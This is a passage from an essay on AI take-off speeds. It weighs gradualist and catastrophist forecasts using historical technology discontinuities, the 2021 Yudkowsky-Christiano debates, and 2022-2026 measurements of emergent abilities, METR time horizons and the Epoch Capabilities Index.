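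A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, sustained. Here is how that compares with Hanson's eras:

| | Time to double | Growth per year | Output after four years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming era | 900 years | 0.08% | 100.3 |
| Industrial era | 15 years | 4.7% | 120 |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 4 years | 19% | 200 |
| One-year doubling | 1 year | 100% | 1,600 |

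In a "slow" take-off, world output would double in four years, growing about 19 percent a year, and then grow faster still. It has never grown at anything like that rate for four years running. At 3 percent, a more usual recent figure, doubling takes about 23 years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* also criticizes the name "slow", using a picture of Mount Everest to show that a slope can be continuous and still very steep.

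Christiano's test also doesn't match the earlier division between sides. Hanson estimated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling yearly within three years of the first clear sign. Suppose output grows by an ordinary 4.7 percent one year, then by 10, 25 and 50 percent in the next three. It more than doubles over those four years, before the yearly doublings start, so Christiano would call the take-off slow. If growth in the last three years is instead 6, 12 and 30 percent, output rises by only about 62 percent over the four years, and he would call the take-off fast.

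Past growth gives the gradual view some support. Writing for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for doublings of world output that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. He found clear cases only before about 3000 BC. The centuries after 1300 come close, but output had fallen beforehand, so part of that doubling was recovery. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this standard, even though it increased the growth rate about sixtyfold.

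World output is still an indirect measure. One reader of Christiano's post objected that economic progress may not accurately represent technological progress.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view. The two lineages separated several million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, and they share most of their DNA. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. If the slightly worse AI is to the powerful one as a chimpanzee is to a human, it will be almost useless, and little will change before the powerful one arrives.

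Yudkowsky had read the history this way in 2008, as a hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear goes in. He called it only a light suggestion. Five million years is long enough for many adaptations, so the difference might be the sum of many changes rather than the result of one. But the gross anatomy of the two brains has not diverged very far, and sophisticated tools appeared rather abruptly some tens of thousands of years ago. He also allowed that this reasoning might not apply at all to AIs that programmers build.

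He drew a second lesson from brain size, which had grown about fivefold over those five million years. Further increases had evidently remained useful all the way up to human level. A working AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, so he saw no reason to expect it to progress at the pace of human evolution.

Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for the abilities that make humans powerful. It selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, and skill at science or at building on other animals' discoveries hardly affected that. Because evolution had barely improved those skills, a small change could improve them enormously. Evolution also cannot select a trait for its benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from advantages shared by a whole group. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout.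 Christiano expected them to find the easy gains early, so that an AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

Ordinary products can also gain an ability suddenly when their makers start working on it. Early mobile phones had no cameras, and their makers worked on calls and battery life. When a maker added a camera, the phone went from taking no pictures to taking them. Camera companies had been working on pictures for over a century and saw no comparable jump. Christiano claims that AI developers are like the camera companies.

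Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thought it held only if there were simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and if people reliably pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. He very roughly guessed a probability of 50 percent for the first condition and 30 percent for the second. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is 15 percent.

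Ngo doubts the first partly because of the arithmetic of copying. If each animal has a 90 percent chance of correctly copying a skill from the one before, the skill passes through about ten animals on average before one gets it wrong. At 95 percent, it passes through about twenty. A small gain in memory or attention can double how long a skill lasts, so culture may become worth having rather suddenly, whatever evolution was selecting for. In that case, the human jump came from the nature of culture, and better-directed selection might not have smoothed it out.

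His doubt about the second comes from the history of AI. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book on simple neural networks in 1969, much of the field dismissed an approach that now dominates it. Developers also leave the details of a modern network to training. They choose what to reward, and nobody fully understands the inner workings that result. They may want usefulness in general but reward whatever is easiest to measure, and training could then produce a powerful ability that it was never selecting for, much as evolution did.

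Pope's later *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the comparison for a different reason. Pope argues that almost everything an animal learned used to vanish when it died, until human culture began to preserve learning and let it accumulate across generations. AI developers already keep what a model has learned after each small adjustment, so they cannot get a similar jump by starting to preserve it. Cultural accumulation accounts for the speed of the human case without a final missing piece in the brain. Pope's argument does not rule out some other simple change that developers have missed, as they missed the value of neural networks for years.

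## Base rates and borrowed labels, 2020–2022

The comparison with chimpanzees rests on one case, but a forecaster needs many to estimate a *base rate*, which here means how often sudden jumps have happened in comparable cases. The research group AI Impacts spent several years collecting cases from the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, including the size of ships, the span of bridges, the power of explosives and the strength of chess programs.

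### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers measured a jump by how many years the gain would have taken at the earlier pace, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new design reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace, so the jump is 95 years. They noted every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

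Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest discontinuities. One measure of an explosive's power is how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. A fourfold gain in a thousand years is one doubling every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 would take a little over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, based on the detailed data rather than these round numbers.

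When the gap is that wide, the choice of curve for the earlier data hardly matters, but in other cases it matters a great deal. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship size did not keep following the hyperbola, and by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for forty years.

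Measuring jumps in years also makes them easier to find in slow fields than in fast ones. If explosives double in power every 500 years, a new one that is only 15 percent more powerful than the last is a hundred years early. The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about fivefold a year, so a ten-year jump would require a nearly ten-million-fold increase. In an online discussion of these base rates, one participant imagined a secret American AI project that had spent a trillion dollars when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the growth rate of the time, spending ten thousand times as much would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump.

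### The ten large jumps

Ten events produced large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Together they affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent.

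That percentage comes from a deliberate search for jumps, so it is not the chance that a technology picked at random will jump. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started from about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, some sent in by readers for a reward, and then looked for data. Because of this selection, they describe their result as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, a trend had on average only about one large, robust jump per thousand years, but those jumps supplied about 14 percent of all the progress made.

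Several famous inventions are missing from the list. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because an earlier drug already worked. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a single result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew much of the field to such networks. It was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that comparison rests on just two years of earlier results.

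Some of the jumps happened when one quantity passed a threshold that had held back progress in another. Ships set the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The first one that could averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of steady improvement entered the record in a single day. AI Impacts measured that jump at 351 years. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships and would not have counted.

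The missile was a similar but more predictable case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, while aeroplanes were flying at a few hundred. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have forecast that the speed record would jump when a rocket first had the range.

Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the measure. The 16 measures that describe a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 had 0.7. Features are easier to push to an extreme because a designer can sacrifice other qualities. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells carried a small payload and the gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to transmit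 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Nuclear weapons also look less abrupt when measured by cost. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to about $111,000. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* adds that by 1950, with more than a hundred bombs in stock, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing. These rough estimates suggest that the economics of bombing changed over several years, even though the physical capability arrived at once. This helps Christiano's 2018 argument, which was about what people would find useful and pay for.

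Another pattern fits his view less well. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace (2015) noted in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the best nuclear weapon of 1960 was about a thousand times as powerful for its weight as the first. Grace warns that nobody has checked this pattern carefully. If it holds, people who have just seen a jump should expect faster progress rather than a return to the old trend.

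### Why 24 percent and 5 percent can both be reasonable

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also contributed to the AI Impacts work, wanted a sample of technologies that nobody had chosen for their discontinuities. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list, including candles, condoms, radar and spaceflight, and read about each, mostly on Wikipedia. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which gives a base rate of 24 percent for big discontinuities.

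Sempere's sample is better suited to estimating a base rate than AI Impacts', but he relied on his impressions rather than measurements. His 12 include the transistor, which he had marked only as a "maybe", and a reader pointed out that computing power per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate when the modern kind of transistor appeared in 1959. AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies, and someone from the group replied that it had found jumps in only three. Sempere guessed that a stricter investigation would confirm about a third of his 12, which would reduce the rate to 8 percent.

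Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had meanwhile been using a starting estimate of about 5 percent for AI. When Sempere objected that this was too low, Shah replied that 24 percent was a reasonable estimate of how likely a field is to have a big jump at some time in its history. His own figure was only for a jump around the time AI first reaches human level.

He had other reasons for going lower. People had worked on AI for sixty years and were now putting great effort into it, so they had probably found most of the easy gains. He also saw nothing that should cause a jump in AI. By contrast, he thought people could have predicted the jumps from nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. The jump under discussion was also enormous, as if the first bomb able to destroy a city could also destroy the whole Earth. Together, these reasons would have taken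 him far below 5 percent if he had been sure of his reasoning. He thought a milder fast take-off, as defined by Christiano's growth test, was more likely.

The two men disagreed less than they seemed to, judging by Sempere's own numbers. After allowing for what he knew about AI, he guessed that it had a 30 percent chance of a large, robust jump at some point and, if it was going to have one, about a 2 percent chance each year. The chance of a jump in a given decade is therefore 0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 5.5 percent. That is close to Shah's figure if AI takes a decade to pass through the human level.

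This calculation treats every decade as equally likely to contain the jump. Yudkowsky argues that a jump is especially likely near human level, because an AI at that level becomes able to improve itself. Surveys of candles and radar or of ships and bridges cannot test that claim, because none of those technologies could work on its own design.

Another reader rejected the exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and variables a historian can make almost anything look continuous. European shipbuilding improved step by step, but the Aztecs did not experience it as gradual. This is a good objection to using continuity to measure how much warning people will get, but it doesn't make the base rate useless for estimating how far ahead of its rivals the leading AI project is likely to be.

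### The conversations of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano began written conversations on a Discord server on 14 September 2021. They hoped to find exactly where they disagreed, preferably on something they could bet on. Several other researchers joined, including Shah, Richard Ngo and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later published the transcripts.

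Christiano based his view on two generalisations: it usually takes a lot of work to make a technology valuable, and the more valuable it would be, the more people work on it. The Wright brothers could invent the aeroplane in a bicycle shop because the first aeroplanes were nearly worthless, so hardly anyone else was trying. He expected powerful AI to come from a giant industry in which few easy discoveries remained. He also predicted that progress in machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but thought that a core research team often gains little from growing beyond about fifty people, and that an invention doesn't always have predecessors that could do much of the same job.

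They also differed over what self-improvement would look like at first. Christiano thought that even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could improve itself after about five person-years of engineering if someone kept its computers running, though extremely slowly. He later suggested that a billion copies might need billions of years. On this view, when an AI can first improve itself matters much less than when it can do so faster than human civilisation improves it.

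Yudkowsky tried to show that gradualist reasoning fails for people. He argued that if good things always have slightly worse neighbours, Steve Jobs should have been able to find someone 90 percent as good as himself to take over Apple. By Yudkowsky's account, Jobs looked and could not. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that ordinary statistics explains this, because someone like Jobs needs several rare qualities at once. If one person in a thousand has each of three unrelated qualities, only about eight people in the world have all three. Christiano thought the record of technologies, and of AI in particular, was a much closer comparison than the careers of chief executives. He seems right, although Yudkowsky could fairly ask how one decides in advance which comparisons are close.

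On 28 September Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, summed up the two sides in a short message. The "catastrophists", as he called them, believed that evolution had been slowly improving our ancestors' brains when "suddenly something clicked", and they expected a similar but sharper break with AI. The "gradualists" believed that human brains had "merely reached a threshold that enabled cultural accumulation", and they expected AI to bring faster cultural change instead of a break. He suggested that the disagreement might depend on how soon an AI could do without human culture. If it must work through human institutions and knowledge for at least a decade, its effects will probably spread more slowly than if it can learn what it needs directly from the physical world.

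Tallinn doesn't explain these labels, and nobody in the conversation connects them with geology or mentions Hutton, Lyell or Cuvier. His example comes from evolution, where "gradualist" was already the name for people who rejected punctuated equilibrium. Whewell's term for the opponents of catastrophism was "Uniformitarians". Even so, by 2022 other writers were using "gradualism" and "catastrophism" for the two ends of the AI debate.

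The labels "catastrophist" and "gradualist" could slightly mislead a newcomer, because they refer to how suddenly someone expects AI to change the world, not whether they expect it to cause a catastrophe. Tallinn described the gradualists' future as possibly unfavourable to humans, and Christiano, a gradualist, has worked for years on preventing AI disasters. The labels also combine claims that the geologists' critics learned to separate. Someone who expects AI progress to speed up enormously without a jump denies uniformity of rate, as Cuvier did, but Tallinn would have to count that person as a gradualist.

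### Whether physics overrides the record

Bensinger objected to using the history of inventions at all. He asked the others to imagine that an alien visits Earth in 1800 and announces that new physics will one day let people build bombs that destroy cities. Someone then asks whether the first such bomb will also destroy the Earth. A list of ships and buildings that improved gradually is almost no help, because the answer depends on how the bomb works. Physics, he said, "doesn't care" what people find impressive. The way each device works explains why a first aeroplane may be feeble while a first nuclear weapon may not be.

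He applied the same reasoning to AI. If AI one year becomes able to reason about the hard sciences as well as people do, forecasters should estimate its effects from what they know about scientific reasoning. General intelligence has already taken over the world once. The first telescope didn't, but he considered that irrelevant to AI. He compared relying on such facts to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

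Shah replied that people use base rates sensibly even when details would be more informative. If someone claims that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton in her house, the chance should be put at less than 10 percent, simply because few people own one. That figure should rise a little on learning that she loves Halloween, and a lot on learning that she runs a haunted house every year. Shah agreed that the alien's mention of "totally new physics" is like the haunted house, and should make people much less confident in the record of earlier bombs. But he knew of nothing similar about AI. Nobody expected anything special to happen when ordinary bombs first became big enough to demolish a football stadium, and he saw no reason to expect anything special when AI reaches human level, apart from the economic effects.

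Bensinger answered that he was relying on a known phenomenon, the human mind, rather than on mysterious new physics. Shah didn't think this settled the question, because he saw no reason to think a brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network. He suspected that Yudkowsky thought it was, and that much of the dispute depended on this disagreement.

Ngo took a position between them. He was fairly persuaded that facts about bombs or telescopes reveal little about intelligence, but pointed out that history also provides evidence about people, such as how often inventors make great leaps of insight and whether forecasters tend to exaggerate how much new technologies differ from old ones. Bensinger accepted that this was evidence of a kind, but thought neither fact would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the force of a nuclear explosion.

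Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large charitable foundation, raised a practical difficulty with Bensinger's view. If ignorance of the underlying facts justifies giving a sudden AI breakthrough more than a 5 percent chance, it seems to justify giving every start-up with a plausible plan to transform its industry more than a 5 percent chance too, though most of those plans fail. He did not think this difficulty applied to the claim that AI might take over the world, since he thought there were good reasons for that claim that did not apply to start-ups.

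The ten events that AI Impacts found provide some support for each side. The missile supports Bensinger, because a calculation about thrown objects would have predicted the leap in speed far better than a list of older weapons. It also supports Shah, because someone could have identified the cause in advance.

Grace distinguishes two sudden changes in the nuclear case that people often confuse. One is the rise in explosive power per kilogram between 1940 and 1945. The other is the sudden start of a chain reaction in a uranium pile, which Yudkowsky used as his model for self-improving AI. AI Impacts attributes the rise in power to nuclear forces, which hold vastly more energy than chemical bonds, and notes that it doesn't seem to come directly from the chain reaction. So nuclear weapons are a good analogy for an AI that draws on a much richer source of ability, if one exists, and the uranium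 pile is a separate analogy for an AI that crosses a threshold in improving itself.

A reader of the transcripts offered another explanation for the bomb's sudden arrival. Engineers improved steam engines by trial and error for 126 years, from Thomas Savery's commercial engine in 1698 to Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of how efficient such engines could be. The builders of the atomic bomb had the theory first and could calculate how much energy to expect, so, the reader argued, their first weapons were close to the best possible. That conclusion goes too far, because later weapons were a thousand times better for their weight. But the two methods do differ, and AI developers now work more like Savery, which is a modest reason to expect their first versions of anything to be poor.

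### SDM and the energy of the Sun

A forum user, SDM, tried to work out what Bensinger's argument would have looked like before anyone understood nuclear energy. SDM imagined two physicists in 1870 discussing whether explosives would ever become suddenly more powerful. The gradualist says that people have already invented gunpowder and dynamite, and that many inventors working along many lines will keep making small improvements. The catastrophist points to the Sun, which produces an overwhelming amount of energy. The gradualist replies that the Sun may just be a huge ball of gas that gravity is compressing, in which case its energy comes from a familiar source on a larger scale.

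The catastrophist then brings in Kelvin, who had calculated that gravity could not have kept the Sun shining for nearly as long as geologists believed the Earth had existed. The catastrophist argues that some unknown and far richer source of energy must therefore power the Sun, and that once people learn to release it, it would be an odd coincidence if the new explosive were about as strong as the best chemical one. The catastrophist can't predict when the new explosive will come or how powerful it will be, but thinks there will probably be a jump. The gradualist accepts the logic but doubts Kelvin's calculation.

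In SDM's comparison, the human mind takes the place of the Sun. AI gradualists see it as a larger version of what computers already do, and AI catastrophists see it as evidence of something undiscovered. SDM thought the comparison failed in one respect. The catastrophist of 1870 had something close to a proof that known sources of energy, however large, could not power the Sun, but nobody has a similar proof that present AI methods could not produce a mind like ours at any scale. Such a proof would have to identify something that brains do and show that no network of the present kind could do it at any size.

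This is a careful version of Shah's point, but it makes the sign of 1870 look clearer than it was. The supposed proof needs two premises, that gravity could power the Sun for only a limited time and that the Earth is much older than that. Kelvin accepted the first but, as his dispute with the geologists showed, rejected the second. To infer an undiscovered source of energy, a physicist would have had to side with the geologists against Kelvin, the leading physicist in Britain. The case for a future jump in explosives therefore depended on the same immense age of the Earth that Lyell had needed for his theory of slow, steady change.

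By the time radioactive dating settled the Earth's age, physicists already knew that atoms contained enormous amounts of energy, so the contradiction was never firm proof while it could still have served as a warning. A gradualist in 1870 could reasonably have said that there was no clear sign of a new source of energy, yet the jump came 75 years later. The lack of a clear sign in AI is therefore some evidence against a jump, but weaker than SDM's comparison suggests.

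## What measurements of AI progress show, 2022–2026

While forecasters compared AI with ships, bombs and the Sun, AI researchers collected data that could show jumps in AI itself. The first apparent jumps came from comparing language models of different sizes, and led to an argument about how to score tests.

### Emergent abilities and how to score them

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, then at Google, and his colleagues called an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted test scores against training compute and found many cases in which the score stayed flat and then rose sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no short arithmetic problems right until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did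 no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. Extending the curve for the smaller models would not have predicted these rises. The rises looked like evidence for Good's guess that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared a critical size.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford suspected that scoring methods were making gradual improvement look sudden. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), they reported that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first. When they instead counted the wrong characters in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made ordinary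 image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

For example, suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and every tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's accuracy on each step by ten percentage points. If mistakes are independent, the model's chance of completing the task is its accuracy on one step raised to the twentieth power.

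| Training compute | Accuracy on one step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 69% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 79% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 82% |

If someone tests the second model on 100 such tasks, it has a 94 percent chance of failing them all, and the tester would probably conclude that it lacks the ability. But it is ten percentage points better at each step than the first model, and an improvement of the same size later raises success on the whole task from 10 percent to 82 percent.

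The sudden rise in the last column is still real. A user who needs a working program gets little from one that is 89 percent correct, so the whole-task score may be the one that matters. But Schaeffer and his colleagues undermined the inference that a sudden rise in the score means a sudden change inside the model. Their result also suggests how to forecast such a rise. Before OpenAI finished GPT-4 in 2023, it used results from much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. It tracked the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself.

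Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, even under smooth scores. Schaeffer and another group of colleagues showed in 2024 why multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict. As a model grows, it may give the right answer more probability but still choose wrongly because a wrong answer gains even more. Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the task in question, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

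Many emergent abilities are threshold effects that researchers could forecast with the right measurements, and a few may be something more. In either case, a jump in ability as models get larger need not be sudden in time. If an ability appears over a tenfold increase in compute, and the compute behind leading models grows fivefold a year, the change takes about seventeen months. It will look sudden to the public if a company releases one model at the start of that period and the next one at the end.

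### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids some of these problems by measuring tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50 percent time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of an expert's work, that a model is expected to complete with 50 percent probability. The model usually works several times faster than the expert, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it runs for two hours.

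To find the horizon, METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones. These are averages, and results vary considerably between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

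Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year. From 2024 the doubling time was closer to four months, a factor of eight a year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year.

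These figures show extremely fast progress but no jump of the kind AI Impacts counted. At the old pace, ten years of progress is about seventeen doublings, or a factor of roughly 145,000. For a jump that large, a model with a one-hour horizon would have to be followed immediately by one that could do a single job requiring more than seventy years of full-time human work.

Even without jumps, the change in pace surprised people who knew the data well. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from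 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable on that set of tasks, which is one reason it built a new set.

Equal steps on this scale may also not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through this range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so part of the speed-up in those years may be an artefact of the scale. That doesn't explain why the horizon has kept doubling so quickly since then, on tasks of many hours.

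The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on tasks, including those they fail. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only an error that grows with task difficulty would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced one by giving harder tasks to more skilled people.

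A more serious concern is that the trend may not hold outside tests with checkable answers. Much of newer models' skill comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a problem and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works best when a computer can check the answer. METR therefore added tasks that require judgement, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

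Companies' own records show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from METR's chart with data from AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had warned that horizons would differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, so the gap alone doesn't refute the trend. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026, which is more damaging to the trend. If that continues, forecasters who apply METR's doubling time to ordinary office work will predict AI's effects there too early.

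### The Epoch index and the break in 2024

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones get nearly everything right. The index links benchmarks through models tested on more than one. Epoch AI assumes that each model has an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b, and that the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))), where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

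To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. But when Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90 percent of cases, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity.

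The break is a change in the rate of progress. The new trend line starts where the old one left off, and two years later it is about 14 points above where the old line would have been. A jump would have put the record well above the old line at once. AI Impacts' standard requires a jump to be worth more than ten years of earlier progress, which here means more than 83 points. The whole gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about 40 points.

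However, the calculation could not have found a jump, because Epoch AI had required the two lines to meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) removed that requirement and compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. The best fit overall used separate lines for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI found that reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

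Epoch AI's September 2026 data give an estimated jump of about 4.7 points. On 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models is at 137.3 points and the line for non-reasoning models is at about 132.6. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year, so the jump equals roughly nine months of progress at that rate. AI Impacts would not have recorded a jump that small, although it often found jumps that came with a lasting change in the rate of progress.

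Since then the record has risen by about 14 points a year in a remarkably straight line:

| Model | Date | Score | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.8 |

The first four models helped to determine the line, so they had to lie near it. GPT-6 Astra is a better test, because Epoch AI had fitted the line to models released up to June. In mid-September, Epoch AI gave the new model a score of 166, almost exactly what the line predicted. That score gives no sign that public models sped up again over the summer of 2026.

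The essay *General capability* argues that the index has no natural unit. A ten-point gain may mean more at one end of the scale than at the other, just as going from an IQ of 115 to 130 may not be the same size of improvement as going from 85 to 100. If so, the way the scale is stretched might produce an apparent speed-up. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between points several years apart, but it matters less for a sudden break. Stretching the scale smoothly multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, so it does not remove a sharp bend or a jump. However, 17 models over four years are too few to show those slopes, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration may be more gradual than its method assumes.

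The change may also not extend to all capabilities. Epoch AI examined four measures and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the index, METR's horizon and a collection of mathematics tests. These three are weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts at an unusual programming problem and no outside tools. A single straight line, with no speed-up, fitted its results best. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed one.

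### Whether AI history is punctuated equilibrium

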